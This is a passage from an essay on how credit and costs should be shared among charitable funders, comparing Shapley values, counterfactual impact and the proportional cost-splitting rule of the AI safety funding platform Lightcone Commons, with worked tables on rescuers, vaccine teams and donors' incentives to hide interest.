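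In his first case, rising water has trapped a hundred miners, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that saves them. Five people are available, so one of them could save ten other people single-handedly while the remaining four save the miners. On the share-of-the-total view, joining the platform counts as saving 100/4 = 25 people, which is more than ten. A rescuer who follows this view therefore joins the platform, and 100 people live instead of 110.

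In the second case, there are only four possible rescuers, all of them are needed to save the 100 miners, and one of them could save 50 people elsewhere. That rescuer's equal share of the miners is only 25, so the rescuer leaves. All the miners die, and 50 people live instead of 100. Alice makes the same mistake when Bob is already committed to P.

A Shapley value that ignores the alternatives repeats both errors. In the first case all five are interchangeable if they intend to stand on the platform, so each gets 20, which is still more than ten. With the alternatives included, the results are these:

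| Case | Shapley value for joining | Shapley value for leaving | Better total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five rescuers, ten lives elsewhere | 26 | 28 | Leaving, 110 to 100 |
| Four rescuers, fifty lives elsewhere | 62.5 | 50 | Joining, 100 to 50 |

The figure of 28 is the average number of lives the rescuer adds across the five possible places in the order of arrival. A rescuer who arrives fourth completes the team of four and adds the hundred miners, while in each of the other four places the rescuer adds the ten lives saved elsewhere. Parfit's cases therefore don't refute the Shapley value. But the gaps of 2 and 12.5 are just the differences in lives saved, divided by the number of rescuers.

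### Three vaccine teams

In *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, David Manheim defends Shapley reasoning on more practical grounds. He worries that effective altruists, by asking only what their own money changes, have learned to treat other funders as rivals. GiveWell, a group that recommends charities, had examined whether its grants for malaria work led large public funders to give less. Manheim sees this as trying to get others to spend their money, even though everyone involved wants less malaria. He argues that a donor who says bed nets saved a life for $5,000 also forgets the health officials, the local distributors and the families who hang the nets.

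His main example has three teams trying to develop a vaccine, each with an independent 50 percent chance of success. Each team has a one in eight chance of being the only one to succeed, so its counterfactual impact is 12.5 percent of the vaccine's worth. The three impacts sum to 37.5 percent, although the chance that at least one team succeeds is 87.5 percent. If a vaccine is worth three times what one team costs, each team looks like a bad investment, and a funder who judges teams by counterfactual impact supports none of them.

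One commenter replied that 12.5 percent is correct only if the other two teams are certain to try. If they are making the same calculation and might drop out, the figure is too low. The three should instead talk, work out how many attempts are worth paying for, and decide who makes them. The commenter gave a case in which a vaccine is worth 8 and each attempt costs 2, and another reader, Vasco Grilo, corrected the Shapley calculation. The same arithmetic can be applied to Manheim's case:

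| | Vaccine worth 3, attempt costs 1 | Vaccine worth 8, attempt costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Net value of one attempt | 0.5 | 2 |
| Net value of two attempts | 0.25 | 2 |
| Net value of three attempts | −0.375 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each of three teams, after costs | −0.125 | 0.33 |
| What teams do if they follow it | None tries | All three try |

In the commenter's case, all three teams see a positive share and go ahead, which halves the value they could have had. With Manheim's own numbers, the Shapley values are slightly negative, so all the teams stay out, although a single attempt would have been worthwhile. Choosing the number of attempts jointly gives the right answer in both cases and uses only the first three rows.

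Another commenter put the objection more generally. Everyone's Shapley values add up to the total, so a group that maximises the total doesn't need to know the shares. A person who maximises only their own share may do harm. For example, a bystander could push paramedics aside to perform first aid and injure the patient's spine. With invented numbers, the paramedics alone would achieve 100, the bystander alone would achieve 80, and the two together achieve 80 because the bystander interferes. The bystander's Shapley value is (80 − 20)/2 = 30, which is positive even though the interference reduced the result by 20.

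Manheim eventually agreed that Shapley values were the wrong tool and edited his post, but he didn't think the replies had solved his problem. He thinks telling funders to model counterfactuals better is like telling them to get the correct answer. The philosopher Toby Ord had suggested that Shapley reasoning suits situations where the other parties haven't yet decided what to do. Manheim thinks large funders are nearly always in that situation, since they give every year and others react.

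He is right about the situation, but the shares don't necessarily help, because Alice still makes the wrong decision when Bob is free to choose but has a poor alternative. Funders who share a goal can plan together, but those who don't, or who care about different projects to different degrees, need a way to bargain over who pays, which is a separate problem from measuring impact. GiveWell's question is still fair, because however cooperative the funders feel, patients lose if its grants push public money into something much less useful.

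### The donor who gives first

GiveWell described the bargaining problem in 2014. It thought the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, a charity that treats parasitic worms, could make good use of $6 million that giving season. A donor planning to give it $1 million thought more highly of the charity and put the figure at $8 million.

If the donor announced the gift in advance, GiveWell would recommend $1 million less to everyone else, and the charity would end up with about $6 million. If the donor waited until the season was over, GiveWell would fill the gap first, and the charity would get $7 million. The donor spends $1 million either way, but the charity gets about $1 million less when the donor is open about the gift.

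They could settle on $6.5 million, which resembles a Shapley division because each side gets half of the disputed million. But the right split depends on what each would have done without the other. A donor who would never have heard of the charity without GiveWell's research has a weaker claim to decide where the extra money goes.

AI safety donors face the same tension. Lightcone Commons, a platform launched in 2026 by the company behind the discussion site LessWrong, compares giving with investing. Investors want to be first because early investors in a good company get more shares for their money, whereas donors want to be last because they have more left for their personal favourites if others pay for the obvious projects.

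### Curves, turns and proportional bills

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has dealt with this since before Lightcone Commons existed. Its "S-Process", short for Simulation Process, starts from the marginal value curves that its advisers draw for each application. In the fund's second 2023 round, six advisers made recommendations for two funders, Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). In the algorithm, advisers take turns allocating some money to whichever application has the highest remaining value on their own curves. The funders can simulate many ways of dividing their money among advisers before settling on one.

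The quality of the curves depends on the time spent making them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, reports that advisers in the fund's 2026 round had more than 200 applications to review after an initial filter. The suggested time for the whole job was 30 hours, or at most nine minutes per application. He spent more time than this, sometimes several times as much, and still felt he had too little.

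Lightcone Commons keeps the basic method but opens it to more donors. In *Lightcone Commons*, Oliver Habryka, who runs it, explains that each funder ranks projects and sets the amount at which funding should move from one project to the next. A funder can also put evaluators on the list and let them decide. Funders who want the same project split its cost in proportion to their total giving in that round. If one would fund a project up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 and the second funder pays the next $50,000.

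Before a round closes, each funder sees where their money would go. If one funder changes a budget or a list, the others may respond, and the round ends only when all of them approve. A funder who fails to send the money within two months can't take part again. The platform takes 3 percent. Evaluators receive 2 percent of the grants they direct, so they have some reason to tell funders what they like to hear.

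### Three million dollars and one million dollars

Suppose one funder gives $3 million in a round and another gives $1 million. Both rank the same project first, and either would fund it alone as far as its money allowed. Under the proportional rule, the larger funder always pays three times as much towards the project as the smaller one.

For a Shapley split, let v(S) be the amount the project would receive from the funders in S. If the project can use $2 million, the larger funder alone would give $2 million, the smaller one alone would give $1 million, and together they would give $2 million. The larger funder's share is the average of what it adds by joining first ($2 million) and second ($1 million), or $1.5 million. The table shows what each funder pays, in millions of dollars, with the larger funder first.

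| Amount the project can use | Proportional split | Shapley split |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.30 and 0.10 | 0.20 and 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.50 and 0.50 | 1.50 and 0.50 |
| 3 | 2.25 and 0.75 | 2.50 and 0.50 |
| 4 | 3.00 and 1.00 | 3.00 and 1.00 |

The Shapley split gives the smaller funder a larger share of the bill when the project is small, because either funder could have paid for all of it. That share falls when the project is larger and the smaller funder could have paid for only part of it.

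If the funders want different amounts, the Shapley split works like the charges for a runway. Suppose the larger funder would stop at $100,000 and the smaller one at $150,000. They share the first $100,000 equally and the smaller funder pays the last $50,000 alone, so the larger funder pays $50,000 in total and the smaller one pays $100,000. Under the proportional rule, they pay $75,000 each.

The two rules are closely related. If the larger funder were three foundations with $1 million each and the same priorities, there would be four identical players. Under the Shapley value, each would pay a quarter of any bill, so the three foundations together would pay three quarters. Lightcone Commons's rule is therefore a Shapley split in which the players are equal amounts of money rather than donors. The result doesn't depend on how donors group themselves, which avoids the problem in Sempere's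 example of the ten government bodies.

With many funders of very different sizes, this matters a good deal. Habryka's tentative list for the first round had eight funders with about $24.3 million between them. If all eight wanted the same $1 million project, they would pay roughly as follows:

| Funder | Planned budget | Proportional split | Shapley split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10 million | $412,000 | $160,000 |
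| Dustin Moskovitz | $5 million | $206,000 | $160,000 |
| Long Term Future Fund | $2 million | $82,000 | $160,000 |
| The smallest donor | $100,000 | $4,100 | $14,300 |

With donors as players, the Shapley split charges six of the eight equally, because each of those six could have paid the whole million alone. Tallinn would pay 1.6 percent of his budget and the smallest donor 14 percent. Small donors seem unlikely to agree to that. The proportional rule also doesn't require estimates of what any donor would have done alone. Lightcone Commons describes the rule as imperfect but good enough.

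Lightcone Commons has now decided its first round of grants. Habryka had expected participants to give between $15 million and $25 million, but the budgets in the table were plans that any funder could change or withdraw. Tallinn's $10 million also depended on others giving $10 million. The other seven planned to give about $14.3 million, and Moskovitz was the only one whose withdrawal alone would have brought that total below $10 million. His $5 million could therefore have decided whether Tallinn's money came in, but its real leverage depends on where Tallinn's money would have gone otherwise, and Tallinn already had another safety fund to give through.

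### Hiding an interest

None of these rules stops a donor from pretending not to care about a project. Suppose the funders with $3 million and $1 million both want a $1 million project, and each also wants to fund projects that the other would never support. If one hides its interest in the shared project, the other pays the full $1 million. The table shows how much each saves by hiding its interest when the other is honest.

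| Rule | Larger funder saves | Smaller funder saves |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | $750,000, or 25% of its budget | $250,000, or 25% |
| Shapley, with donors as players | $500,000, or 17% | $500,000, or 50% |

If both funders hide, the project gets nothing. Under the proportional rule, they at least have the same incentive to hide relative to their budgets, while under the Shapley split the smaller funder's incentive is twice as strong as before.

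A funder can also understate its budget. If the smaller funder brings only $500,000 to the round and spends the rest privately, it pays a seventh of the bill under the proportional rule, about $143,000 instead of $250,000. Under the Shapley split, it pays $250,000 instead of $500,000. Sharing credit by Shapley value doesn't remove these incentives either. Alice can no longer gain credit by waiting, but a donor who cares more about a favourite project than about credit still gains by letting Bob pay.

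Advisers can gain in a similar way by misreporting their curves. Two advisers each have $100,000 to allocate, and they take turns allocating $50,000. Both think a shared project should get the first $100,000, and each also has a favourite project that could use $100,000. If both are honest, each gives $50,000 to the shared project and $50,000 to their favourite. If one understates the shared project's value, the other funds it alone, and the dishonest adviser's favourite gets $100,000 instead of $50,000.

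Mowshowitz, a paid evaluator on the platform, accepts that people can game the process but thinks it will be obvious when they do. That seems plausible among a few advisers who have argued about the same organisations for years. An adviser who praises a project in discussion and then gives it a low curve will have to explain why. It is less convincing for the newly rich AI employees the platform hopes to attract. Nobody knows their priorities yet, so nobody can tell a donor who is hiding an interest in a project from one who has none. The chance to respond before a round closes helps only a little, because a funder who badly wants a project will pay for it even after others drop out.

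Habryka has removed one incentive to exaggerate by giving matching pledges no automatic boost in Lightcone Commons. Evaluators have to judge for themselves whether a pledge would bring in new money. A commenter who had used a pledge in the older process welcomed this change, because much of the matched money would have come anyway. He also said it would be odd to count a donor's gift through one fund as a match for the same donor's gift through another.

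The platform also reduces the cost of being the first to fund a project. A funder can give a trusted person a budget for immediate grants. If that person gives a project $10,000 and the next round then funds the project, the $10,000 goes back into the early grantor's budget, and the project gets its money months sooner. But repayment is most likely for projects that other funders were going to support anyway, so an early grantor who wants to keep the budget full will lean towards safe choices. Habryka's solution is to encourage funders to repay part of the money for projects that narrowly miss funding, and to give larger budgets to people whose early grants turn out well.
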